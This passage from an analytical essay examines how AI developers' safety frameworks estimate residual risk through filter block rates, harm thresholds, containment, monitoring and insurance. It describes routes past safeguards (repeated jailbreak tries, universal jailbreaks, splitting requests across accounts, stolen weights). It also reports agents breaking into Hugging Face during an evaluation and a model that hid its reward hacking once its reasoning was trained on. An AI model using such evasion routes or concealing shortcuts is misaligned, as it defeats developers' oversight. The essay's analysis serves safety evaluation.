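| The same, with a 5% chance that thieves have taken the weights | 10% on average | 2.9% |
| Filter, and each attacker tries five times before a ban | 23% | 7% |
| Filter, and each attacker tries 20 times | 64% | 19% |
| The same, with a universal jailbreak in circulation for three months | 73% | 21% |

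A company could truthfully report a 95% block rate in every row except the first. The calculation behind it has several steps, each requiring an assumption that can't be inferred from the block rate.

**The number of attackers.** If 400 attackers try once each, instead of 40, the yearly chance rises from 1.6% to about 15%. Google accepts weaker safeguards where past attempts at misuse are rare. But past attempts are a poor guide to how often people will try to misuse a new ability, because they could not try before it existed.

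If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Independence is a strong assumption. A filter that always recognises a certain request will block it every time, so repeating it doesn't help. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better than 64% chance.

A ban after five tries helps only if the attacker cannot open another account. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can get around some classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it across accounts. OpenAI's list of possible tests includes measuring how many accounts its testers can create without detection.

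A block rate is an average over the attacks in a test, but real attackers do not choose their attacks at random. In Anthropic's automated test, 4.4% of the 10,000 prompts succeeded, which is 440 prompts. Someone who finds a prompt that works reliably can reuse it, even if most others fail. If that person publishes it, others can use it without having to find their own, until the company patches the filter.

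One answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, which favours the defender. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate answers and each try has a 5% chance of success. With one try at each answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. With 20 independent tries at each it is about 1.2%, and with 100 it is 94%. This calculation doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, because the same method unlocks every answer. This is why Anthropic asked its testers for one method that worked on all ten of its questions.

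Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the company's filters. Refusal training also offers little protection, because a few dozen examples of harmful questions and answers can be enough to undo it, according to the Forum. In the example, a 5% chance of theft would leave a yearly risk of about 1.4% even with a perfect filter.

Anthropic judged in May 2025 that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Google argues similarly that, in biology, the people who would gain most from the model's help have few resources and are unlikely to be able to mount a sophisticated theft. These are sensible judgments about who the attackers are, but they are separate from any test of the filter.

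If the 40 attackers can switch to a rival model that offers the same help without a filter, the yearly chance of an attack from any source is about 33%, with or without the first company's filter.

A safeguard must be running wherever the model is used. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI said it believed, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. But the break-in came from an internal evaluation, so the production safeguards did not protect Hugging Face.

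Companies usually combine several safeguards, so estimates of the remaining risk also depend on an assumption about whether the safeguards share weaknesses. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss 0.25% if they fail independently, but may still miss 5% if both have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes testing safeguards in combination as well as separately. It adds that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the estimates are more likely to overstate the risk than understate it.

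According to the Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to calculate residual risk in this way. They combine test data on how much effort getting past a safeguard takes with expert estimates of attackers' number, skill and persistence. They can then vary each input to see which matters most. In the table, the number of tries matters far more than the 5% chance of theft. The result is no more reliable than the experts' estimates, but if a company published the inputs, outsiders could at least dispute particular numbers.

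### How bad a harm has to be

A probability also has to be the probability of something, and the companies cover harms of very different sizes.

| Document | Harm it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident |
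| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | "Severe" harm at its critical levels and "significant" harm at lower levels, without figures |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | "Catastrophic" harm in its plain meaning, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |

The bar for harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is higher than the one in its Frontier Governance Framework by a factor of about 40 in deaths, if "thousands" means at least 2,000, and by a factor of at least 200 in money. The lower figures come from California's law. An attack that killed 200 people would fall under the Frontier Governance Framework but well below the bar in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it set the higher bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

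The lower limit on harm has had surprisingly little effect on the capability thresholds. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the upper two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, in places word for word. For example, a model still reaches the middle biological tier when it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. If OpenAI had derived the thresholds from the amount of harm, a much lower limit should have lowered at least some of them. OpenAI may think that the same capabilities would lead to both the smaller and the larger disasters, but it does not explain this.

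The new framework covers more kinds of harm, adding manipulation and a broader category of losing control of a model. OpenAI also says there that it considers both the scale and the probability of harm when assessing residual risk, so a measure that only reduces the damage can count as mitigation.

Google introduced its lower levels in April 2026. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". The framework doesn't define the boundary between significant and severe harm, so an outsider cannot tell which of the two 200 deaths would be.

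Anthropic declines to adopt any legal definition of catastrophe in its policy and deals with California's figures in separate compliance documents. For new chemical and biological weapons, it is concerned with events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. An attack that just met OpenAI's higher threshold would fall far short of that scale.

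These differences can change what a claim of mitigation means. Suppose a safeguard reduces the deaths in a possible attack from 5,000 to 500. Under the Preparedness Framework, the attack no longer counts as severe harm, so OpenAI could report that it had eliminated this risk of severe harm. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, 500 deaths is still ten times the specified figure of 50.

### Limits, containment and fast response

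Some safeguards still help after an attacker has got past the filter. A company can limit how many requests a customer makes in an hour, or how long an agent works without a person's approval. These limits do little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, but they can reduce the harm from repeated misuse. If a criminal uses a model to send fraudulent messages that each earn the same amount on average, halving the number of messages halves the loss.

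Containment restricts what a model can access. An agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, may have no internet connection and few permissions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such controls can limit harm even when other safeguards fail.

OpenAI relied heavily on containment when it concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and a pause in internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. The pause was temporary, and OpenAI reported a few days later that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August after putting new requirements in place.

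The Hugging Face incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI now combines them with monitoring. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models have no internet connection during training, and the system automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that one has reached the internet anyway.

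The same report gives a figure for response time, which is rare. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. This is specific enough to test, but it excludes the time before the instruction. If noticing a problem takes an hour, the 35 seconds are only about 1% of the time the model has had to do damage. Estimating how much smaller the harm would be also requires the time to detection and the speed at which the harm grows.

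Timing also determines whether a response reduces the probability of a harm or its severity. If a company bans someone who is still planning a biological attack, the ban makes the attack less likely. If it bans a hacker who has already entered 10 of 100 target systems, the ban makes the attack smaller. If it bans someone after a contagious pathogen has been released, the ban may achieve nothing.

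### Harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable"

The Preparedness Framework focuses on harms for which a late response is of little use. A risk becomes a Tracked Category, an area for which OpenAI sets capability thresholds, only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion means that people feel the severe harm as soon as it occurs, or that no feasible measure can prevent it from following. OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which has the same criterion, informed the list.

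There is a good case for the criterion. A company can learn from experience with harms that it can correct after they appear, but it cannot correct a pandemic this way, so it has to prepare for one before the first case.

But the criterion leaves out many harms that build up slowly and can be stopped partway. Fraud, political manipulation and emotional dependence on a chatbot can each affect very many people over months. Usage limits and fast responses work best for such harms, because most of the damage is still to come when somebody notices the problem. So the framework is weakest on severity partly because of how OpenAI chose which harms to cover. A slow harm can still qualify if it is irremediable, which is partly why OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement.

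Persuasion was one of the harms that OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025. OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed societal solutions and that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but it did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. In his article *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion calls for a response from society, but not that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed out that the earlier version of the framework had a Critical threshold for a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

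His objection seems right about the most extreme cases, because a model with that ability could do severe damage before society had time to respond. The objection is less persuasive for ordinary propaganda, where a company can observe a campaign and shut down the accounts.

A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework because the framework follows legal requirements. OpenAI wrote that monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing before release. Google's current framework also covers manipulation, but cites the slower pace of the harm and society's ability to defend itself as reasons against costly security measures. That seems a better use of the distinction, since a slow harm calls for different safeguards but can still be very large.

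### Equal averages and different worst cases

A company that can afford only one measure may have to choose between preventing a disaster and limiting its damage. The earlier example of a filter and containment showed that two measures can save the same amount on average but spread the savings differently across years. That difference matters more when the possible harm is a rare disaster.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which gives an average of 100 deaths a year. One measure cuts the chance to 0.1%. Another leaves the chance at 1% but limits the deaths to 1,000. Both reduce the average to 10 deaths a year.

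| | Prevention | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deaths in an attack | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Average deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one attack in 50 years | 5% | 39% |
| Deaths to plan for in a 1-in-200 year | 0 | 1,000 |
| Deaths to plan for in a 1-in-2,000 year | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The last two rows show that the choice of planning standard can decide which option looks better. A planner who prepares for anything with at least a 1-in-200 chance in a given year would ignore the attack under prevention, where its chance is only 1 in 1,000, so prevention would look perfect. A planner who looks at 1-in-2,000 events would see ten times as many deaths under prevention as under containment.

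Mistakes also affect the measures differently. If the true chance of an attack is ten times the estimate, the average rises to 100 deaths a year in both cases. But containment still limits the worst attack to 1,000 deaths, which is an advantage when nobody can estimate the probability well. Containment loses this advantage if the limit fails, as OpenAI's isolated environments did.

The two measures would fare differently under the companies' standards. Read literally, Google's test of adequacy favours prevention, because prevention cuts the likelihood of harm by 90% and containment leaves that likelihood unchanged. Google could avoid this result by counting only severe harm, or by relying on the wider list of factors in its assessment, which includes consequences. Containment would count under Anthropic's standard only if 1,000 deaths were too few to be catastrophic.

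Containment could count as better than prevention under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An attack that kills 1,000 people arguably falls short of "thousands", so containment would leave no severe harm, while prevention would leave a 0.1% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths. The contained attack would still kill 20 times as many people as the figure of 50 in OpenAI's other framework.

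## Monitoring as mitigation

AI companies list monitoring among their mitigations, even though monitoring on its own does not make a disaster less likely, as prevention does, or smaller, as containment does.

### When a monitor reduces the loss

A monitor reduces the harm from an event only if it covers the activity, detects the event and triggers a response that arrives before the harm is done.

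The invented company's monitor recorded 90% of successful attacks, but nobody acted on the records, so the whole expected loss of $100 million a year remained. If the company hires staff who stop half of the detected attacks before any damage occurs, this prevents 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the loss, and $55 million a year remains. The company could still quote the 90% detection rate, which is twice the actual reduction in expected loss.

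That 90% is a share of all successful attacks, including those the monitor doesn't cover. A company might instead test detection only on the traffic its monitor covers. If the monitor covers 80% of traffic, perhaps because some customers run the model on their own computers, the prevented share is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36%, and $64 million remains.

Because the factors multiply, the prevented share can't exceed the smallest of them. In the original example, raising detection from 90% to 99% would save another $4.5 million. Stopping 60% of detected attacks in time, instead of 50%, would save $9 million, so this company should work on response speed first.

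Many harms build up over time, so a late response may still prevent part of the damage. The table shows how much of a ten-day harm a response would prevent.

| How the harm builds up | Prevented by a response after three days | Prevented by a response after nine days |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first day | 0% | 0% |
| The same amount each day | 70% | 10% |
| Twice as much each day as the day before | 99% | 50% |

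Whether a response time is good therefore depends on the harm. A response after nine days prevents little of the damage from a steady fraud, but it still halves the damage from one that doubles every day.

False alarms can slow the response. Suppose the company's customers hold 100 million conversations a year, 200 of which are attempts at misuse. The monitor flags 90% of the attempts and one in 10,000 of the ordinary conversations, which makes 180 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Staff have to check about 28 flags a day, fewer than 2% of them real. A single reviewer who can check 20 a day falls steadily behind, and after a month a new flag waits about 12 days for review. The detection rate is still 90%, but few responses arrive in time. Automatic blocking would remove the wait, but it would also block about 10,000 ordinary conversations a year.

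### Stopping, limiting, deterring and learning

Some monitors stop an act before it is complete. OpenAI's examples of usage monitoring include automatic blocking of unsafe requests and answers and, for AI agents, a system that requires a human to approve an action before the agent can take it. Such monitors are filters, and they make harm less likely. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers would also fit this description. An auditor can test such a monitor like any other filter, by counting the attacks that get through.

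Other monitoring limits the scale of misuse that has already begun. OpenAI's usage-monitoring claim, one of the three it can make about malicious users, mostly concerns this kind of monitoring. The claim rules out harm only on "an unacceptable scale", so it allows some harm, and nobody can check it without knowing how much. That is a reasonable approach to fraud, where the company can ban an account after the tenth victim instead of the ten-thousandth. For a biological attack, the acceptable scale is presumably zero, so monitoring would have to lead to an intervention while the attacker was still preparing.

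Monitoring can also deter people from trying. If 50 of the 200 attackers gave up because they feared being caught, the expected loss would fall from $100 million to $75 million before the monitor had detected anything. The response team would reduce it further, to about $41 million. Deterrence only works if attackers know about the monitoring, expect the company to identify them and have something to lose. OpenAI lists measures that could deter attackers, including identity checks, permanent bans and channels to law enforcement, but doesn't estimate how many they would deter. That number would be difficult to estimate because nobody can count the people who never tried. A fall in detected attempts could mean that attackers had given up, that they had moved to a rival model, or that the monitor had become worse at detecting them.

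Finally, some monitoring only informs later decisions. Google may update its assessments of residual risk after release using what it calls post-market monitoring, which includes information about incidents. OpenAI uses monitoring after launch to find out whether it needs more safeguards. In the invented example, this kind of monitoring leaves the current year's loss at $100 million. If the company learns from the records that half of the successful attacks exploit one weakness, and fixes it, the next year's loss falls to $50 million. The reduction comes from the fix and starts when the fix is in place. A company that counts this kind of monitoring as a mitigation on release day is counting repairs it has not yet made. If a catastrophe could happen only once, monitoring may reveal the weakness too late to prevent it.

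### Monitoring clauses in the frameworks

The companies' frameworks can be compared on coverage, detection and response. None of the four documents in the table gives a numerical detection rate or response time.

| Framework | Coverage | Detection rate | Response and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | All agent actions logged, as an example | Proposed as a test, without a figure | Enforcement within "an acceptable time frame" |
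| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not stated | Not stated | Teams investigate and contain incidents, with no time limit |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | High-risk deployments, for one optional type of monitoring | Not stated | Escalation and account moderation, with no time limit |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | All critical AI-development activities, as a plan | Not stated | "Quickly", in a recommendation to the industry |

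OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to covering all three conditions. To guard against malicious users, it suggests having testers measure each monitor's recall (the share of harmful uses it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). It also suggests setting deadlines for the staff who detect misuse and enforce the rules, and checking their record of meeting those deadlines.

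The examples for misaligned models, which might cause harm without any malicious user, are more demanding. OpenAI would log every action by an agent in a database that nobody can edit. Testers would train or play a hostile agent to check that monitors detect its harmful behaviour with high recall. Either the system would block what the monitors flag, or OpenAI would need studies showing that suitably expert users reliably act on the flags "before significant harm occurred". This last condition is the one most often missing elsewhere. But all of these examples are in an appendix of illustrations, and OpenAI says they are not a definitive list of what it will do.

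OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework is vaguer. It says OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and that response teams then investigate the incident and, if necessary, contain it. This range of sources is realistic, but a company that learns of misuse from the press has probably missed the chance to prevent it.

OpenAI's framework relies most on monitoring for manipulation, the risk it has analysed least. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation and has no capability tiers for it. It favours monitoring for manipulation after release, but does not state what share of campaigns it expects to detect or how quickly it would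 act. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell how much of the risk the monitoring removes.

The top tier for loss of control in the same document describes a model so stealthy that monitoring it and its reasoning "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". By OpenAI's definition, then, monitoring alone could not be an adequate mitigation for such a model, though OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

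Google's framework uses the phrase "monitoring and response" when it introduces deployment mitigations, "monitoring and analysis" in its list for misuse, and "monitoring and escalation" in its list for misaligned models. Analysis alone doesn't stop misuse, but the misuse list also includes account moderation. If Google would otherwise find the remaining risk of a high-risk internal deployment unacceptable, it may add chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out while it works on a task.

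Anthropic is the most specific about coverage. Its plan for models that can automate AI research includes a state it calls "eyes on everything". The company would keep logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search them for security threats, for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and for training that departs from Anthropic's published principles for its models. Anthropic decides which activities are critical. The plan does not specify what the company would do if it found a problem, or how soon. Anthropic would publish noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

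Anthropic has some reason to emphasise detection in this case. In its recommendations on sabotage by AI systems, it treats "irreversible" sabotage as generally meaning sabotage that goes unnoticed. If a model secretly tampers with the training of its successor, the company can repair the damage as long as somebody finds it before the successor is in use, so mitigation depends mostly on detection. The assumption that detected harm can be repaired is weaker when the harm is immediate, such as a break-in at another company.

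For misuse by customers, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what their models do or have measures for "quickly detecting and acting on" violations, and that they make a strong case that these are difficult to get around reliably. The recommendation covers response as well as detection, but "quickly" is as vague as OpenAI's "acceptable".

Companies may have good reasons not to publish detection rates, which could help attackers judge their chances of evading detection. That is a reason to give the figures to an auditor in confidence, though doing so doesn't help a reader who has only the public framework.

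### Training on a model's written reasoning

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning can detect cheating on programming tasks far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. But the method depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing, and Google has described a case in which this became less common.

The cheating here is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google wanted to estimate what happens when a developer scores a model's written reasoning during training.

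In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage of the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

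These percentages measure different things, and a rough calculation shows how they are related. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start of training, and the number then rose in line with the 26% figure.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | Up 26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | Down 10% |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | About four times as many |

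The model was probably taking more shortcuts than before, but counting hacking-related words would have shown a 61% improvement, and counting every shortcut the model mentioned would have shown a much smaller one.

The monitor also became less useful. Someone reading the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and at most 64% by the end. If the invented company's detection rate fell from 90% to 64% and its staff still stopped half of the detected attacks, the remaining loss would rise from $55 million to $68 million. The company would also record fewer attacks, which a manager could easily mistake for progress.

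Google compared this run with a similar one in which the model's thoughts were hidden. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions in the first. It doesn't establish that this training also caused the rise in shortcuts, since a model may learn more of them during training anyway. The size of the effect could also differ in a larger run.

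Google could detect the problem because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. A company that uses a falling count as evidence of mitigation needs a second measure that is independent of the indicator it penalises or rewards. The same problem can arise without training, because a team whose target is to reduce the number of flagged conversations can meet it by flagging less.

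A detection rate may not carry over to a new model either. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

### Harms that are hard to test before release

Monitoring is most valuable where the harm depends on what people do with a model after release. Before release, a company can test whether a model changes volunteers' opinions, but it can't test whether somebody will use the model to run a propaganda campaign, how many people the campaign will reach or whether they will believe it. OpenAI therefore has a reasonable argument for monitoring manipulation after release.

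Testing a model for harmful manipulation can warn a company that it needs a better monitor before release, even if the test is a poor guide to what will happen in society. The test's limits are therefore a weak argument for skipping it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report devotes about eleven pages to assessing the model against the company's threshold for harmful manipulation.

Monitoring can also be easier on legitimate users than filtering. A filter strict enough to stop most attackers may also block a security researcher trying to fix a flaw. With monitoring, the researcher can continue while staff look into suspicious patterns, provided any harm would develop slowly enough to allow that. Logs also help with misuse that nobody foresaw, because once staff discover it, they can search older records for other accounts that did the same thing.

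Monitoring also provides evidence about other safeguards. OpenAI lists the number of jailbreaks found through monitoring and user reports as possible evidence of how robust a model is. Anthropic uses threat intelligence to keep assessing the danger from jailbreaks. This evidence comes from real attackers, who may behave differently from paid testers.

Evidence from monitoring can also accumulate much faster than evidence from disasters. The invented company's filter is supposed to block three-quarters of 200 attempts a year, which should reduce successful attacks from 2 a year to 0.5. If it blocks only half, the company should expect 1 successful attack a year. The company couldn't tell these two rates apart by counting successful attacks for one year. But if a monitor records every attempt that gets past the filter, the company should count about 50 when the filter works as intended and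 about 100 when it blocks only half. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so one year of monitoring would be enough to reveal the weaker filter.

Under its framework, Google may accept weaker mitigations where there have been few attempts at misuse, but the number of attempts it records depends on how well its monitor detects them. If there are 200 attempts, a monitor that detects 90% of them will record 180, while one that detects 10% will record 20. With the weaker monitor, the company could conclude that misuse is rare and that it needs fewer safeguards.

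## Passing the risk to users, deployers and the public

A developer can also respond to a risk by making someone else responsible for part of it. It can buy insurance, write a contract, publish a guide for businesses that build on its model, or advise a government. NIST distinguishes transferring a risk from mitigating it, but companies list some of these measures among their safeguards. Some of the measures do make harm less likely.

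### The loss, the duty and the harm

Insurance, liability clauses and indemnities (promises to pay another party's losses) move the financial loss.

AI developers shift the duty to prevent harm onto others through usage policies, developer guides and parental controls, and by leaving filtering or monitoring to whoever deploys their models.

The harm itself can also move. If a company helps large banks protect themselves and criminals attack small banks instead, the harm shifts to the small banks without being recorded in any contract.

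The financial loss, the duty to prevent harm and the harm itself can fall on different people. Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions. Its contract with the developer makes the clinic responsible for checking the answers, and the clinic's insurer pays any claims. A patient who takes a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice still suffers the injury. The developer could cite the contract as evidence that it had mitigated the risk of bad medical advice, but the contract makes the patient safer only if the clinic checks the answers.

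Companies often pass on duties in mild terms. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which allows the company to release model weights openly, promises "guidance to model deployers" through a Developer Use Guide. Deployers would have to read it and run suitable safeguards themselves. Anthropic, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), told software developers that they "should shorten their patch cycles", which makes them responsible for fixing flaws faster. OpenAI lists contributing to "improved public policy and pandemic preparedness" among its safeguards for the most dangerous biological abilities, and governments would have to do most of that work. None of these phrases binds the recipient. A usage policy is firmer because a customer who breaks it can lose access, but the protection depends on the developer noticing the breach.

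### Four tests of a transfer

Passing on a duty lowers the total risk only if the recipient prevents more harm than the developer stops preventing. Four questions help to judge this:

1. Does the recipient know about the risk?
2. Is the recipient able to act on it?
3. Has the recipient accepted the duty?
4. Does the recipient act?

Only action reduces harm, but the other three questions are useful because anyone can ask them before there are results, and the answers help explain why a recipient has done nothing. Acceptance matters because two parties may each assume the other is handling a problem. Clicking "I agree" under a long set of terms may count as acceptance in law, but it is poor evidence that the person knows what the risk is.

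The invented company's filter reduced its expected loss from misuse from $100 million a year to $25 million. If the company removes the filter and asks its customers to install equally good ones, and the customers who comply handle 60% of the attempts at misuse, the expected loss is 0.6 × $25 million + 0.4 × $100 million = $55 million a year. That is more than twice the loss with the company's own filter, even though most attempts at misuse are still filtered.

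If the company keeps its filter and the same customers add a check that stops half of what gets through to them, the loss falls from $25 million to $17.5 million. So even when customers are similarly diligent, total risk can rise or fall depending on what the developer does after asking for their help.

### Who is best placed to prevent the harm

There is a good argument for giving deployers some of the duty, because they know their setting. A school knows how old its pupils are, and a toxicology laboratory knows why its staff ask about poisons. The developer may see only the text of the conversations. A filter strict enough for the school would also obstruct the laboratory's work.

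Liability can also give deployers a reason to take care. Suppose a deployer could prevent $20 million of expected losses by spending $2 million on checks. If the deployer has to pay for the losses, it can expect to save $18 million overall by running the checks, but if the developer pays for all of them, the deployer saves $2 million by skipping the checks.

This incentive weakens when the possible loss is larger than the deployer's assets. A firm with $5 million in assets and a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage creates an expected loss of $5 million. But the firm can lose only its assets, so its own expected cost is $500,000. It has no financial reason to buy a $1 million safeguard that would prevent all the damage.

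Insurance can weaken the incentive further unless the insurer makes careful behaviour a condition of cover. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes early signs that insurers consider a company's AI practices when deciding whether to offer cover, though industry members expected standard approaches to take time. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should do this more. It also cites the 2008 financial crisis as a warning, because insurers covered mortgage products they could not properly assess and helped to spread the losses.

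The case for transferring risk is much weaker for individual users, who often can't see or control the hazard. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. A parent can set controls only on accounts they know about, and can't test how the model behaves in a long conversation. Product safety standards rank information for users last among protective measures for similar reasons. A person whose face appears in a fake video may never have used the model or seen its terms.

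Early records of AI harm suggest that deployers have had little direct experience of liability so far. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear. Some cases involving them may be slow to reach court or may settle privately. But the threat of being sued may not yet be making many deployers more careful.

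### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

In January 2026 American insurers gained three standard clauses for excluding generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. The clauses come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a supplier of standard policy wording that is unrelated to the international standards body of the same abbreviation. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes descriptions of the clauses from Verisk, the office's parent company.

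| Clause | What it removes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, a category that includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products and completed work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) is broadly worded. Its clause for products excludes injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. The definition covers trained systems that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the AI's output contributes to a later injury,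 the insurer may refuse to pay.

Rosanes reported that by April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use these clauses or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. These are regulatory records, so the count doesn't show how many policies contain an exclusion. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler in July said that insurers were still deciding how broad to make their exclusions, and Jergler expected their use to become clear only as policies came up for renewal. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported that no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) replaced the lost cover.

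Other insurers were adding cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It found that Munich Re's public materials emphasise models whose performance declines over time, Armilla's emphasise false output and wider AI liability, and Coalition's emphasise deepfakes. Armilla sells its policies through Lloyd's of London with backing from companies including Swiss Re and Axis Capital (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*).

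Leung and colleagues studied what insurers publicly claim to cover, and they caution that they would have found substantially fewer examples if they had required evidence from policy wording. Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI, so the parties may find out only after a loss whether a policy applies. The party that holds the duty may also lack cover. Liability insurance for technology errors is designed for suppliers of AI tools, not the businesses that deploy them, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*.

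Insurance is least dependable for the largest harms. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that its insurance might be insufficient for a catastrophic AI incident and that there might be no single insurer able to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities in the filing. If these are promises to customers, as is common in software contracts, they move losses to Anthropic without limit.

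The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, lists the size of possible losses among the main reasons generative AI is hard to insure. It is also hard to insure because many businesses rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay no more than about $180 million in 99 years out of 100. If all the firms use one model and its failure would cause all their losses at once, the insurer can expect to pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only truly new problem among those they studied.

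Insurance offers little help with the risks that safety frameworks cover, because those risks are mostly catastrophic. Victims and taxpayers would bear whatever the developer and its insurers could not pay. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policy measures to strengthen the insurance market, mainly because he thinks insurance could speed up the use of AI.

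### Open weights with a guide for developers

Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, just as someone who stole the weights could. Only the deployer can then monitor the model.

A business that reads Meta's guide would know the risks it describes and might have the staff to install a filter. Someone who gets a copy of the model from a friend may never see the guide, and a hobbyist may not be able to follow it. Downloading a model doesn't show that a person has accepted a duty to protect others. Meta also can't observe most private use, so it would struggle to learn how many deployers follow its advice.

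The guide could still prevent accidents in proportion to the number of people who follow it, but it offers almost no protection against deliberate misuse. Even if nine in ten deployers install every recommended safeguard, an attacker can use the tenth deployer's system or run a private copy.

Meta's framework mentions the guide under transparency, as a way to share information about how the company develops and evaluates models. Meta does not rely on it to prevent catastrophes. If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, Meta will deploy it only after validated mitigations have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". In an open release, those mitigations would have to work even if the people running the model did not cooperate. Removing dangerous material from the training data might meet this condition, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that users can add the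 missing knowledge later.

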